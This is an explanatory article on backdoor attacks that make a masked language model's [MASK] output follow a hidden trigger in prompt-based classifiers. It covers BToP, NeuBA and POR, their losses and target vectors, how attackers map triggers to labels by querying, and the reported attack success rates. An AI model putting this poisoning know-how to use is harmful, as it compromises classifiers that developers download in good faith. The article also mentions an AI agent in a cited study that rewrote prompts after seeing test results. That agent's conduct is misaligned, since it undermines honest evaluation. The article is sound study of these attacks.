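# Backdoors that control the mask prediction in prompt-based fine-tuning

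## How a masked language model is turned into a classifier

A masked language model is a neural network that predicts missing words. Given a sentence with the marker [MASK] in place of one word, it produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The best-known masked language model is BERT, which Google released in 2018. RoBERTa is a later model with nearly the same design. Developers use these models to build classifiers, programs that sort film reviews into positive and negative or social media posts into hateful and harmless. One way to build a classifier is to phrase the task as filling in a missing word. The developer appends "It was [MASK]." to a review, and the review counts as positive if the model gives "great" a higher probability than "terrible".

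Training a masked language model from scratch is expensive, so developers usually download one that somebody else has published. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a model with a backdoor, which is a planted response that occurs only when the input contains a particular token or phrase, called the trigger. With some backdoors, the trigger makes the model produce what the attacker trained it to produce at the [MASK] position, and that output determines the class. The attacker can plant this kind of backdoor before anyone has decided what the classifier will be for.

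### Predicting a hidden word

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a model on about 3.3 billion words of unlabeled text from books and English Wikipedia. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and picked 15% of the tokens at random for the model to predict. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with [MASK] and 10% with random tokens, and left the other 10% unchanged. Training then adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the original tokens more probable. The 80/10/10 rule was meant to reduce a mismatch between training and the usual way of adapting BERT to a task, in which the input contains no [MASK]. Fill-in-the-blank classification largely avoids this mismatch because it keeps [MASK] in the input.

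Inside the network every token has a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller BERT and 1,024 in the larger one. Each layer updates every vector with information from the tokens on both sides. The vector that leaves the last layer at the [MASK] position is the mask vector, h in the formulas below. The output layer holds a vector of the same length, w_v, for each word v in the vocabulary. It scores the word by the dot product w_v · h, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For vectors of similar length, the score is highest when they point in the same direction. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

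p([MASK] = v) = exp(w_v · h) / Σ_u exp(w_u · h)

The sum in the denominator runs over all words u in the vocabulary. This formula slightly simplifies BERT's output layer, which first passes the vector through one more fully connected layer and adds a learned constant, called a bias, to each word's score (*Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, 2023).

### From a word to a class

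A developer who wants a classifier has to supply a template and a verbalizer. The template is the fill-in-the-blank text around the input, such as "It was [MASK]." The verbalizer is a table that assigns certain vocabulary words, the label words, to classes. A class is as probable as its label words are together, which *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) writes as a sum:

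p(y | x) = Σ_v p([MASK] = v | T(x)), for all v in V_y

Here x is the input, T(x) is the input inside its template, and V_y is the set of label words for class y. Many verbalizers have only one word per class. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, considered using several words per class and found no significant gain.

For the review "The jokes fall flat and the plot never starts.", the template appends "It was [MASK]." The verbalizer maps "great" to positive and "terrible" to negative. The numbers below are made up, and the vectors have two entries instead of 1,024. Suppose the mask vector is (1, −2), the vector for "great" is (3, 1) and the vector for "terrible" is (2, −1). Then "great" scores 3 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 1, and "terrible" scores 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−2) = 4. The exponentials of these scores are 2.7 and 54.6. If the exponentials for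 all the other words in the vocabulary add up to 142.7, the total is 200, so "great" has a probability of 1.4% and "terrible" 27.3%.

The other 71% of the probability is on words outside the verbalizer. The classifier compares only the probabilities of the label words and outputs "negative", with 95% confidence if it rescales the two probabilities to sum to one. If the developer had also listed "awful" as a negative label word, and its probability had been 9%, the negative class would have reached 36.3% before rescaling.

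For this to work across a whole task, the mask vectors of positive reviews have to lie close to the vector for "great", and those of negative reviews close to the vector for "terrible". *Modeling Data Diversity for Joint Instance and Verbalizer Selection in Cold-Start Scenarios* (2025) uses this condition to choose label words when no labelled examples exist yet. Once the mask vector is computed, the class depends only on that vector, the word vectors and the verbalizer.

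### Three ways of adapting the model

The classifier in the example had no training on film reviews. Developers normally adapt the model with labelled examples first. Methods for doing this differ in what the training changes and where the answer comes from.

| Method | Weights that change | Output token read | New classification layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | All of the model's weights | [MASK] | No |
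| Prompt-tuning | Only the added prompt vectors | Usually [MASK] | Usually not |
| Conventional fine-tuning | All of the model's weights and the new layer | [CLS] | Yes |

Conventional fine-tuning, which Devlin and colleagues introduced with BERT, passes the output vector of [CLS], a special token at the start of every input, to a new layer with one row of weights per class. It uses no template or label words. Prompt-based fine-tuning keeps the original output layer and trains the whole model to give the right label word a high probability. In prompt-tuning, the developer freezes the model and adds vectors to the input that correspond to no real word. Training adjusts only those vectors. P-tuning is a well-known method of this type.

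The new layer is hard to train when labelled examples are scarce. For a two-class task on RoBERTa-large, it has 2,048 weights, which start as random numbers and must be learned from perhaps 32 examples. Prompt-based fine-tuning adds no weights. The vectors for "great" and "terrible" already reflect what the model learned in pre-training, and the task resembles the one it was pre-trained on. Gao and colleagues tested both methods on RoBERTa-large with 16 labelled examples per class (16 shots), averaging the results over five random draws of examples. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, prompt-based fine-tuning reached 92.7% accuracy and conventional fine-tuning 81.4%. On SNLI, where the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 77.2% and 48.4%.

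Gao and colleagues developed the method on these two datasets, so the gaps may overstate its advantage. The gaps also depend on the prompt. When [MASK] was placed at the end of the SNLI template instead of between the two sentences, accuracy fell to 65.8%. The choice of label words mattered surprisingly little. Using "cat" for positive and "dog" for negative still gave 91.5% on SST-2, and even "terrible" for positive and "great" for negative gave 83.2%, though accuracy varied much more between draws. Because fine-tuning can change all the model's weights, the model can learn to use nearly any pair of words.

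A broader and more recent comparison also favours prompt-based fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026) ran both methods on RoBERTa-large as baselines for their own method. With 16 shots, prompt-based fine-tuning averaged 90.5% on eleven datasets and conventional fine-tuning 84.7%. However, an AI agent ran much of the study, and it rewrote the prompts for some of these datasets after seeing test results on them. Six further datasets provide a cleaner check, and there the averages were 65.2% and 61.4%. Conventional fine-tuning did much better on one of the six, CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. It scored 69.9%, against 57.8% for prompt-based fine-tuning. The advantage of prompt-based fine-tuning also shrinks with more labels, and was only about 0.6 percentage points on the eleven datasets with 512 training labels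 in total. The method therefore best suits people who have a few dozen labelled examples and a model downloaded from the internet.

### Current use

Classification through [MASK] is a minority method today. A guide to fast classifiers, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), presents BERT with a layer on [CLS], and *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for tasks without labelled data, compares other families of models, including large language models. But the underlying models remain common. Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, report that encoders, the class that includes BERT, account for most downloads from the Hugging Face model hub, and that the most popular are still old ones like BERT and RoBERTa. They trained ModernBERT, an updated encoder, to answer instructions with a single word at [MASK]. After full fine-tuning on seven datasets, it averaged 84.67%,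 nearly the same as the 84.39% for ModernBERT with a classification layer. The same instruction training worked poorly on RoBERTa-large in tests without labelled examples, and Clavié and colleagues left few-shot use to later work. The technique also appears in specialised tasks. *Hate Speech Classification In Roman Urdu* (2026) uses label words such as "muhabbat" (love) and "nafrat" (hatred), *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) applies a template and a verbalizer to veiled hate speech, and *Boosting Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Text Classification via Label-guided Distance Scaling* (2026) uses BERT's mask vector as its summary of a text. Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, applies the idea to larger models, of seven and eight billion parameters, which generate text by filling in masks, and compares "yes" with "no" at a single [MASK].

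### The attack setting

The attacker controls only the pre-trained model, and only until it is published. In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) assume that the attacker has a clean model and plain text but no access to later tasks, their data or the resulting classifiers. The attacker trains the clean model a little further, so that a rare token such as "cf" triggers the planted response, and uploads it to a public hub. A developer downloads the model, chooses a task, a template and label words, and fine-tunes it on labelled examples that the attacker has never touched. If the backdoor survives fine-tuning, anyone who knows the trigger can insert it into a text and change the classifier's prediction.

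The same poisoned model has to work in very different classifiers. Xu and colleagues tested theirs on six datasets with four templates each. One classifier sorts tweets by filling the gap in "[MASK] speech" with "harmless" or "hate", and another sorts news with "politics", "sports", "business" and "technology". Developers may also let an algorithm search for a good template, or replace the template's wording with trained vectors. In *NOTABLE*, Mei, Li and colleagues (2023) want their attack to work with all of these choices. They also explain that the attacker can find out which trigger leads to which class by sending the finished system a few texts with different triggers, for instance through its programming interface.

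*Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* assumes a stronger attacker, who has the later task's training data and has chosen a target class, as a worst case for the defender. Results from that setting do not carry over directly to an attacker without this information.

Researchers judge these attacks by clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on inputs without a trigger. It has to stay near that of an untampered model, or the developer would notice the loss and choose another model. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack changes the prediction as intended, but definitions of success differ between papers. Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful if any one of several triggers overturns a correct prediction, while Mei and colleagues require the model to predict the specific wrong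 class the attacker wanted.

Xu and colleagues concede that their attack, BToP, works only if a developer happens to download the poisoned copy of the model. The attacker also doesn't know the label words, and so can't simply train the model to prefer "harmless" to "hate". BToP instead ties each trigger to a fixed mask vector and leaves the choice of label words to the developer.

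## Training the model to give a fixed vector at the mask

To tie a trigger to a fixed mask vector, the attacker briefly continues training the model on ordinary sentences. When a sentence contains a trigger, the training pushes the mask vector towards a target vector the attacker chose beforehand. On sentences without a trigger, the model continues its original task of predicting hidden words. Xu and colleagues published the method in July 2022 in the findings volume of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

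### The two losses

A loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, and training changes the weights to reduce this number. BToP adds two losses together.

The first is the backdoor loss. For one sentence and one trigger, it is the L2 distance between the mask vector and the target vector, which is the ordinary straight-line distance. To compute it, one subtracts the vectors entry by entry, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. Xu and colleagues average this distance over all triggers and all sentences:

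L_B = (1/K) Σ_i (1/|D|) Σ_x ‖h(x, t_i) − v_i‖₂

K is the number of triggers, and D is a set of sentences in which [MASK] replaces one word. h(x, t_i) is the mask vector for sentence x with trigger t_i inserted, and v_i is the target vector for that trigger. In the earlier film review example, the mask vector was (1, −2), so its distance from a target of (1, 1) would be 3. The target depends only on the trigger, so the model has to learn to produce nearly the same mask vector for each trigger, whatever the rest of the sentence says.

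The second is the masked-word loss, L_P, from ordinary pre-training. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the original word, so a probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11 and 10% gives a loss of 2.3. The total loss is L = L_P + L_B.

The backdoor loss makes the triggers work, and the masked-word loss keeps the model useful on clean sentences. Without the masked-word loss, the mask vector could drift towards a target on clean sentences too, and clean accuracy would fall. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) warn of this drift in a closely related attack in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*.

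Xu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large this way with six triggers, each a single rare token such as "cf" or "mn". They made one pass through 30,000 sentences from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They chose several triggers because the attacker can't match targets to labels in advance, and more targets improve the chance of reaching every class. It is unclear how much of the training text contained a trigger. The formula pairs every sentence with every trigger, which would make 180,000 triggered inputs, but the paper's introduction describes poisoning only a small portion of the data.

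### Six target vectors

The mask vector in RoBERTa-large has 1,024 entries, so each target needs 1,024 numbers. Xu and colleagues start from patterns of four numbers, two of them +1 and two −1, and repeat each pattern 256 times. There are exactly six such patterns, and they form three pairs. The table shows only the signs of the four numbers:

| Pattern | Opposite pattern |
|---|---|
| ++−− | −−++ |
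| +−+− | −+−+ |
| +−−+ | −++− |

Dot products confirm the arrangement. Every target has length 32, the square root of 1,024. The two patterns in the first row have a dot product of −1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −4, and 256 repetitions make this −1,024. That is the lowest possible value for two vectors of this length, so the targets point in opposite directions. The same holds in the other rows. Patterns from different rows have a dot product of zero, so their targets are at right angles. For example, (−1, −1, +1, +1) and (−1, +1, −1, +1) give 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Of the fifteen pairs of targets, three are opposite and twelve are orthogonal. Opposite targets are 64 apart and orthogonal ones about 45.

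Xu and colleagues state this geometry without arguing for it, but Shen and colleagues give a reason for using opposite vectors. Suppose a classification layer turns a vector V into class scores W·V + B, where W and B are learned numbers that the attacker can't know or change. To hit the other class of a two-class task, the attacker wants a second vector that negates every score, giving −W·V − B. The closest available choice is −V, which gives −W·V + B. If B is small, a trigger that produces V leads to one class and a trigger that produces −V leads to the other. The same argument applies to label words, because each word's score is mainly a dot product with the mask vector. Negating that vector reverses the order of "great" and "terrible", unless their biases differ by more than their dot products do.

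Shen and colleagues also compared two layouts for their targets. The first had nine vectors running from all −1 to all +1, with an eighth of the entries flipped at each step. The second divided the vector into three blocks and filled each with either +1 or −1, which gave eight vectors in four opposite pairs. On AG News, a dataset with four news topics, the triggers reached 95% of the classes on average with the second layout and 75% with the first. Neighbouring vectors in the first layout point in similar directions, so they probably often landed in the same class. BToP's closest targets are at right angles, further apart than in either layout, but Xu and colleagues did not test whether this helps.

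Xu and colleagues don't specify exactly where in the network the target applies. They refer only to the "output embedding" of the mask token, which has 1,024 numbers. RoBERTa's output layer, like BERT's, contains an extra fully connected layer, and the target could apply to the vector that enters it or the one that leaves it, since both have this length. The location affects the argument about opposite vectors, because opposite targets give exactly opposite dot products with every word vector if they apply after the extra layer, but generally not if they apply before it, where a nonlinear function follows.

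### From [CLS] to [MASK]

The idea of tying triggers to output vectors comes from attacks on conventional fine-tuning. In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) observed that a conventional classifier bases its decision on the model's output vector alone, so an attacker who controls this vector controls the predicted class, even without knowing what the classes are. Their attack, NeuBA, adds a trigger to a copy of each clean text and trains the model to give a fixed output vector for that copy, alongside the original pre-training task. They also applied it to image models, using small chessboard patches as triggers. Xu and colleagues name NeuBA as the algorithm they adapted, and Zhiyuan Liu of Tsinghua University is an author of both papers.

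Shen and colleagues developed the same idea in an attack called POR ("predefined output representation"). Both groups describe their work as the first of its kind, though Shen and colleagues compared POR with NeuBA in their experiments. POR can also fix the vectors of ordinary tokens for tasks where the classifier labels each token separately, such as finding names in a text.

Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023) ran all three attacks in *LMSanitator* and described their losses in the same terms. NeuBA and POR use the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between corresponding entries.

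| | NeuBA | POR | BToP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token with the fixed vector, for classification | [CLS] | [CLS] | [MASK] |
| Distance to the target | Mean squared error | Mean squared error | L2 distance |
| Loss that preserves normal behaviour | Masked-word loss | Difference from a frozen copy of the model | Masked-word loss |
| Training text | BookCorpus, 40,000 steps of 160 examples | 280,000 samples from WikiText-103 | 30,000 sentences from Wikitext |

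BToP uses a different token and distance measure from NeuBA but keeps its loss for preserving normal behaviour. It differs from POR in all three. Moving the target to [MASK] was the essential change, because a prompt-based classifier makes its prediction from the vector at that token and doesn't use the [CLS] vector.

The change of distance measure affects the balance between the two losses. Suppose every entry of the mask vector is 0.1 away from its target. The mean squared error is then 0.01, while the L2 distance over 1,024 entries is 3.2. A masked-word loss is often around 1 or 2, so in an unweighted sum the L2 distance would still count heavily when the mean squared error would hardly matter. Using the L2 distance probably pulls the mask vector closer to its target, at some risk to the model's other abilities. Xu and colleagues don't compare the two measures, so it is unclear how much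 the change contributes to BToP's high success rates.

### Preserving normal behaviour

POR uses a stricter safeguard than BToP. Shen and colleagues keep a second, frozen copy of the original model and run both copies on the same text. On clean text, the loss penalises any difference between their output vectors at every token. On triggered text, it does the same for every token except [CLS], whose vector it compares with the target. In principle, this changes only the [CLS] vector, and only when a trigger is present. However, the attacker has to run two models during training.

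The masked-word loss needs no second model because the text supplies the right answer. But it constrains only the predictions for hidden words, so the vectors inside the model can change as long as the original words stay probable. BToP's published objective also has no term that keeps the other tokens' vectors from changing when a trigger is present, though this hardly matters to an attacker who is interested only in [MASK].

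The same loss probably protects BToP better than it protects NeuBA. If BToP's training pulled the mask vector towards a target on clean text, the model would predict the wrong words and the masked-word loss would rise at once. NeuBA attacks the vector at [CLS], where the model has no hidden word to predict, so that vector could drift on clean text without raising the loss much. Wei and colleagues suspect that something like this happens, and that some clean sentences set off NeuBA's backdoor. They also could not get NeuBA's training to converge on three of the models they tried, and blame the design of this loss.

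Their accuracy figures give this suspicion some support. They compared NeuBA and POR on four BERT and RoBERTa models, which they froze and adapted with P-tuning v2. On RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the models lost an average of 3.6 percentage points of clean accuracy after NeuBA and 0.8 after POR. The test used only 277 examples, so a 3.6-point loss is about ten examples. On Yelp-5, a set of reviews with one to five stars, the average losses were closer, at 2.3 points for NeuBA and 1.9 for POR.

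BToP's safeguard doesn't fully prevent a loss of accuracy either. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, accuracy at detecting fake reviews was 85.9% with the clean model and 83.8% with the backdoored one. When Wei and colleagues froze RoBERTa-large and used P-tuning, the loss was much larger on Yelp-5, where accuracy fell from 60.8% to 49.9%, but on AG News it fell only from 90.3% to 88.7%. They explain that P-tuning adds few weights and so depends more on the pre-trained model. Fine-tuning all the weights may repair some of the damage. Since Wei and colleagues tested BToP and POR with different adaptation methods, their figures don't show which safeguard works better on the same classifier.

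### What the training changes inside the model

Shen and colleagues looked for the part of the network that produces the fixed vector. A model like BERT looks up an input vector for each token in a table and then processes these vectors in its layers. The team swapped the tables of a clean BERT and one with the POR backdoor, and ran both hybrids on 200 clean and 200 triggered texts. The backdoored layers produced the same output on triggered text even with the clean table. The clean layers with the backdoored table behaved almost like the clean model. The training had therefore stored the response in the layers, not in the trigger's input vector.

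They then examined attention, which lets each token draw information from the others. In the sentence "I love the uw movie", where "uw" is the trigger, BERT splits the trigger into "u" and "##w". In the backdoored model, [CLS] attended strongly to "u" from the seventh layer through the twelfth, which is the last. In the clean model, it attended very little to either piece. Inserting "u" alone did not produce the fixed vector, however often they repeated it, because the earlier layers first had to combine the two pieces. BToP may well work similarly, with [MASK] in place of [CLS], but these experiments covered only POR.

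The trained model also doesn't reproduce its target exactly. When Wei and colleagues planted POR in RoBERTa-base, the output vectors on triggered text had the same pattern of plus and minus signs as the designed vector, but different values.

### The cost of poisoning

The extra training takes little compute. Wei and colleagues poisoned RoBERTa-base in less than 25 minutes and RoBERTa-large in under 70 minutes on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. These times are for their attacks of this type in general, not for BToP alone. Their standard setup used 5,000 sentences for each of six triggers and another 5,000 clean ones, close to the amount in the original BToP experiment. NeuBA had used far more data, with 40,000 training steps of 160 examples each, or 6.4 million examples in total, and Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on a server with eight graphics cards.

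An attacker can easily publish a backdoored model. Shen and colleagues uploaded clearly labeled backdoored models to Hugging Face and found that anyone could publish and download such models freely. They report that Hugging Face confirmed the threat was serious.

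## How a fixed vector turns into a label

The poisoned model produces nearly the same mask vector for every text containing a given trigger, so those texts tend to get the same class regardless of their other content. The class depends on the attacker's vector, the developer's label words, and fine-tuning.

### The calculation for two label words

Suppose the verbalizer has one word per class, "good" and "bad". Each word's score is the dot product of its word vector with the mask vector h, plus the word's bias. Subtracting one score from the other gives

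score(good) − score(bad) = (w_good − w_bad) · h + (b_good − b_bad) = d · h + b

where d is the difference between the two word vectors and b is the difference between the two biases. The classifier answers "good" if the result is positive and "bad" if it is negative. With a trigger in the text, h is close to the target vector v, so the sign of v · d + b determines the label. The size of the result determines the confidence. A difference of 3, for instance, gives the winning word 95% of the probability that the two words share.

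In RoBERTa-large, v and d have 1,024 entries each, but each BToP target repeats a pattern of four signs 256 times, so every fourth entry of d gets the same sign. One can therefore add up the entries of d at each of the four positions and apply the signs to the four totals. Suppose these totals are (0.3, −0.1, 0.4, 0.2), and treat them as d. The pattern ++−− then gives 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.4 − 0.2 = −0.4, and its opposite, −−++, gives +0.4. The table shows all three pairs, first with no bias and then with b = 0.5.

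| Pair of opposite targets | v · d | Labels if b = 0 | v · d + 0.5 | Labels if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ++−− and −−++ | −0.4 and +0.4 | bad and good | +0.1 and +0.9 | good and good |
| +−+− and −+−+ | +0.6 and −0.6 | good and bad | +1.1 and −0.1 | good and bad |
| +−−+ and −++− | +0.2 and −0.2 | good and bad | +0.7 and +0.3 | good and good |

Without a bias, each pair of triggers reaches both labels. With a bias b, a pair reaches both only if the absolute value of v · d is larger than b, so a bias of 0.5 in favour of "good" leaves only the ±0.6 pair able to do so. Five of the six triggers then lead to "good", leaving one for an attacker who wants "bad". With a bias of 0.7, that trigger would also lead to "good".

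Placing the pairs at right angles offers some protection against this. The squares of the three values are 0.16, 0.36 and 0.04, which add up to 0.56. For BToP's patterns, this total depends only on how far the four entries of d are from their average, so a small value from one pair means larger values from the others. With a total of 0.56, at least one value must be 0.43 or more in magnitude. Three pairs pointing in similar directions could all give values near zero. Wei and colleagues write that attackers usually plant several orthogonal vectors to make sure that at least one leads to the label they want. Orthogonality makes this more likely but can't ensure it, because all six targets give zero if the four entries of d are equal.

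### Where the argument breaks down

The calculation assumes that the scores depend linearly on the target vector. This assumption fails if the attacker's training fixes the vector that enters the extra layer before the word scores, because the scores then depend on that vector through a nonlinear function.

A simple function of this kind keeps positive entries and sets negative ones to zero. It turns (1, 1, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 0, 0) and the opposite target into (0, 0, 1, 1). With the same d and no bias, the results are 0.2 and 0.6, so both targets lead to "good". The other two pairs give 0.7 and 0.1, and 0.5 and 0.3, so all six triggers would produce the same label. BERT and RoBERTa use a smoother function, then recentre and rescale the vector. Recentring would restore the symmetry in this small example, but in general it does so only partly. It is therefore plausible, but not guaranteed,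 that opposite targets produce opposite labels.

With more than two classes, the argument is weak even for a linear layer. The classifier picks the label word with the highest score. If the biases are negligible, reversing the target reverses the ranking, so a pair of opposite targets reaches the classes that ranked first and last. Another pair won't necessarily reach the classes in between. The made-up scores below are for a four-class news classifier with no biases.

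| Target | politics | sports | business | technology | Class chosen | Class chosen by the opposite target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ++−− | 3 | −3 | 2 | −2 | politics | sports |
| +−+− | 3 | −3 | −2 | 2 | politics | sports |
| +−−+ | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | politics | sports |

All six triggers lead to politics or sports. The classifier can still recognise business news, because other mask vectors give that class the highest score, but none of the planted targets does. For example, subtracting the second target from the first gives a vector that scores 4 for business, −4 for technology and 0 for the other two. If the classifier has biases, each pair of targets is no longer guaranteed to produce two classes.

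How many classes an attacker can reach depends on how the targets are spread out. Shen and colleagues assumed that the labels' regions are evenly distributed in a hypercube, the many-dimensional version of a cube, and placed their targets at its corners. *UOR* (2023) argues that targets set by hand are probably only locally optimal and may not suit other models. Its method learns the target vectors during backdoor training, on the reasoning that vectors covering the whole space evenly are more likely to hit different labels. However, both attacks fix the vector at [CLS] for classification, so their results don't show how well six targets at [MASK] cover the classes of a prompt-based classifier.

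### Learning which trigger gives which label

When the attacker publishes the model, they know v but not d or b. Those depend on the label words, which the developer chooses later, and on fine-tuning, which can change the word vectors and biases. The problem is worse in conventional fine-tuning, where the new classification layer starts from random numbers. Shen and colleagues note that a different random start can produce a different layer, and so a different label for the same trigger.

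With a prompt-based classifier, the attacker could try to guess the label words and compute v · d in advance. Many sentiment classifiers use words like "good" and "bad", whose vectors are in the published model. But the result is useless if the guess is wrong, and if v · d + b is close to zero, a small change during fine-tuning can reverse its sign.

The reliable way to learn which label each trigger produces is to query the finished system, as Mei and colleagues propose. For BToP this could take as few as six queries, one per trigger, since the label should hardly depend on the rest of the text. The same trigger then works on later texts without further searching. Xu and colleagues point out that attacks that search for a misleading wording of each text often need hundreds of queries per text.

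An attacker could infer the labels even if the system doesn't report them, for example by posting harmless test messages on a platform that removes hate speech and watching which ones disappear. Without any feedback, the attacker would have to pick a trigger at random. In the example with b = 0.5, a random choice would give "good" five times out of six and "bad" once.

### BToP's results on six datasets

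Xu and colleagues tested BToP on six tasks. Five have two classes. Three of these are relevant to safety, namely detecting fake reviews, fake news and hate speech on Twitter, and the other two use the film review datasets IMDB and SST. The sixth task, AG News, has four classes. They fine-tuned all the weights of RoBERTa-large for ten passes through the training examples, using 16 shots for most tasks and 64 for fake reviews and fake news, which they considered harder.

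Each dataset had four templates. Two added a phrase containing [MASK], such as "It was [MASK]." or "[MASK] speech", before or after the text. The other two, called null templates, added only [MASK], again before or after the text. The table gives percentages averaged over the four templates.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, untampered model | Clean accuracy, backdoored model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
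| Fake reviews | 85.9 | 83.8 | 99.7 |
| Fake news | 76.8 | 75.2 | 99.8 |
| Hate speech | 81.8 | 79.3 | 99.6 |
| IMDB | 85.7 | 84.4 | 98.1 |
| SST | 85.5 | 88.9 | 99.9 |
| AG News | 87.1 | 86.0 | 100 |

The attack success rate was at least 98.1% on every dataset, averaged 99.5%, and stayed high with more training examples. The backdoored model lost between 1.1 and 2.5 percentage points of clean accuracy on five datasets and gained 3.4 on SST, for an average loss of about 0.9 points. These differences are hard to distinguish from noise, since the untampered model's accuracy varied by ±7.1 points on fake news and ±4.4 on hate speech. The gain on SST is probably also chance, because nothing in the attack should improve sentiment classification. A developer who compared the two models on a small test set would have little reason to suspect the backdoored one.

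The trigger was always between the text and the template, which put it right next to [MASK] in the null templates and at most a few words away in the others. The experiment therefore didn't test how well a trigger works in the middle of a long review, far from the mask.

### Two ways of counting success

Xu and colleagues consider only texts that the classifier labels correctly without a trigger, and they count an attack as successful if any one of the six triggers changes the prediction. Mei and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the classifier predicts the class the attacker intended, and they divide the number of successes by the total number of triggered texts.

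With two classes, a score near 100% on Xu and colleagues' measure requires at least one trigger for each label. A trigger that always produces "good" changes the prediction for every text the classifier had rated "bad" and no others, so with equal numbers of "good" and "bad" texts it would score 50% on its own. BToP's results on the five two-class datasets are therefore good evidence that the attacker could reach both labels. The lowest average over four templates was 98.1%, on IMDB, so no single template scored below 92.4%.

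The 100% attack success rate on AG News is less informative. A trigger set that reaches only one of the four classes would score about 75% on evenly distributed news, because it fails only on articles already in that class. A set that reaches two classes scores 100%. In the made-up example above, the attacker can turn politics into sports and every other class into politics, which gives a perfect score even though no trigger makes the classifier output "business" or "technology". The AG News result shows that BToP's triggers reached at least two classes. Xu and colleagues don't report which classes each trigger produced, so their claim that the classifier outputs labels specified by the attacker remains untested for this dataset.

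Counting an attack as successful when any one of several triggers works also counts some successes that happen by chance. Xu and colleagues tried sets of three random phrases on classifiers built from an untampered model, and at least one phrase changed the prediction for 4% to 33% of the texts, depending on the dataset and phrase length. The comparison with BToP is rough because these phrases had three or five words each, whereas BToP uses six single tokens. Still, chance can explain only a small part of a rate above 98%.

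The measure that Mei and colleagues use has a different weakness, because it can count ordinary mistakes as successful attacks. On SST-2, their BERT without a backdoor still had an attack success rate of 11.2%. It misclassified 9.9% of the clean texts, which probably accounts for most of this figure. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out texts that the classifier gets wrong from the start.

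Mei and colleagues also ran BToP and scored it by their own, stricter measure. With hand-written templates, it succeeded on 98.5% of SST-2 texts, 93.5% of tweets in a toxicity task and 80.1% of items in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They used a smaller BERT model than the original experiments and mostly different tasks, so the lower figures can't be attributed to the stricter measure alone. The results suggest that BToP can often produce a chosen label in a two-class task, though less reliably than its original results imply. For tasks with more classes, researchers would need to measure directly which labels the triggered texts receive.

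### Triggered inputs in unrelated tasks

The closest available measurement comes from a different kind of backdoor. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind NeuBA, studied what happens when an attacker plants a backdoor for one task and a user adapts the model to another. They trained BERT, GPT-2 and two other language models to classify film reviews from IMDB or news from AG News. In 1% of the training examples, they replaced the first word with a trigger such as "Trump" and changed the label to one they had chosen. They then removed the classification layer, froze the model and trained a new layer for an unrelated task. They compared predictions for test texts with and without the trigger.

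One of the unrelated tasks was DBPedia, in which the model sorts descriptions into 14 classes such as companies, athletes and animals. The table shows how BERT classified the descriptions containing "Trump".

| Original task and target label | Most common DBPedia class with the trigger | Share with the trigger | Share without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, negative | Animal | 99.88% | 6.09% |
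| IMDB, positive | Album | 80.84% | 19.24% |
| AG News, science and technology | Animal | 98.87% | 17.01% |
| AG News, business | Company | 100.00% | 10.82% |
| AG News, sports | Athlete | 99.99% | 7.98% |
| AG News, world | Office holder | 99.94% | 9.54% |

In five of the six cases, nearly all triggered texts went to one class. Two of the results paired related meanings, since business led to companies and sports to athletes. But science and technology led to animals, as did negative film reviews, and the team concluded that similar meanings were not the root cause. The original target label is therefore a poor predictor of the label in a new task, just as BToP's target vector is a poor predictor of the label until someone queries the classifier.

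To measure the size of the shift, Zhang and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ_x P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the share of triggered texts that the classifier assigns to class x, and Q(x) is the same share for clean texts. D is zero if the trigger doesn't change the distribution of predicted classes. If all triggered texts go to a class that receives a share q of clean texts, D equals log(1/q), so it is larger when that class is normally rare. For the negative IMDB backdoor on DBPedia, D was 2.79, almost exactly the value it would have if every triggered text were classified as animal.

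The collapse didn't occur in every test. With "Bolshevik" as the trigger and negative as the target label, BERT assigned 61% of the DBPedia texts to companies, 19% to means of transportation and 15% to animals. For BART, another of the four models, the film review backdoors barely changed a spam filter's predictions, with D below 0.002 for both target labels. For a backdoor without a fixed target label, the team gave triggered news random wrong labels. The response to this backdoor spread out more in one of three tests, a task with three gender classes, where the triggered texts split into 27%, 25% and 48%. On IMDB, 99.3% still went to one class.

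Zhang and colleagues regard these shifts as a problem for the attacker because a user might notice them. They found that the attacker can largely remove them by also training the model on four other tasks in which the trigger appears with correct labels. On a set of online shop products, this reduced D for BERT from 0.96 to 0.001, while the attack on film reviews still succeeded in 99.75% of cases. BToP's attacker, by contrast, needs the trigger to work in tasks nobody has specified yet.

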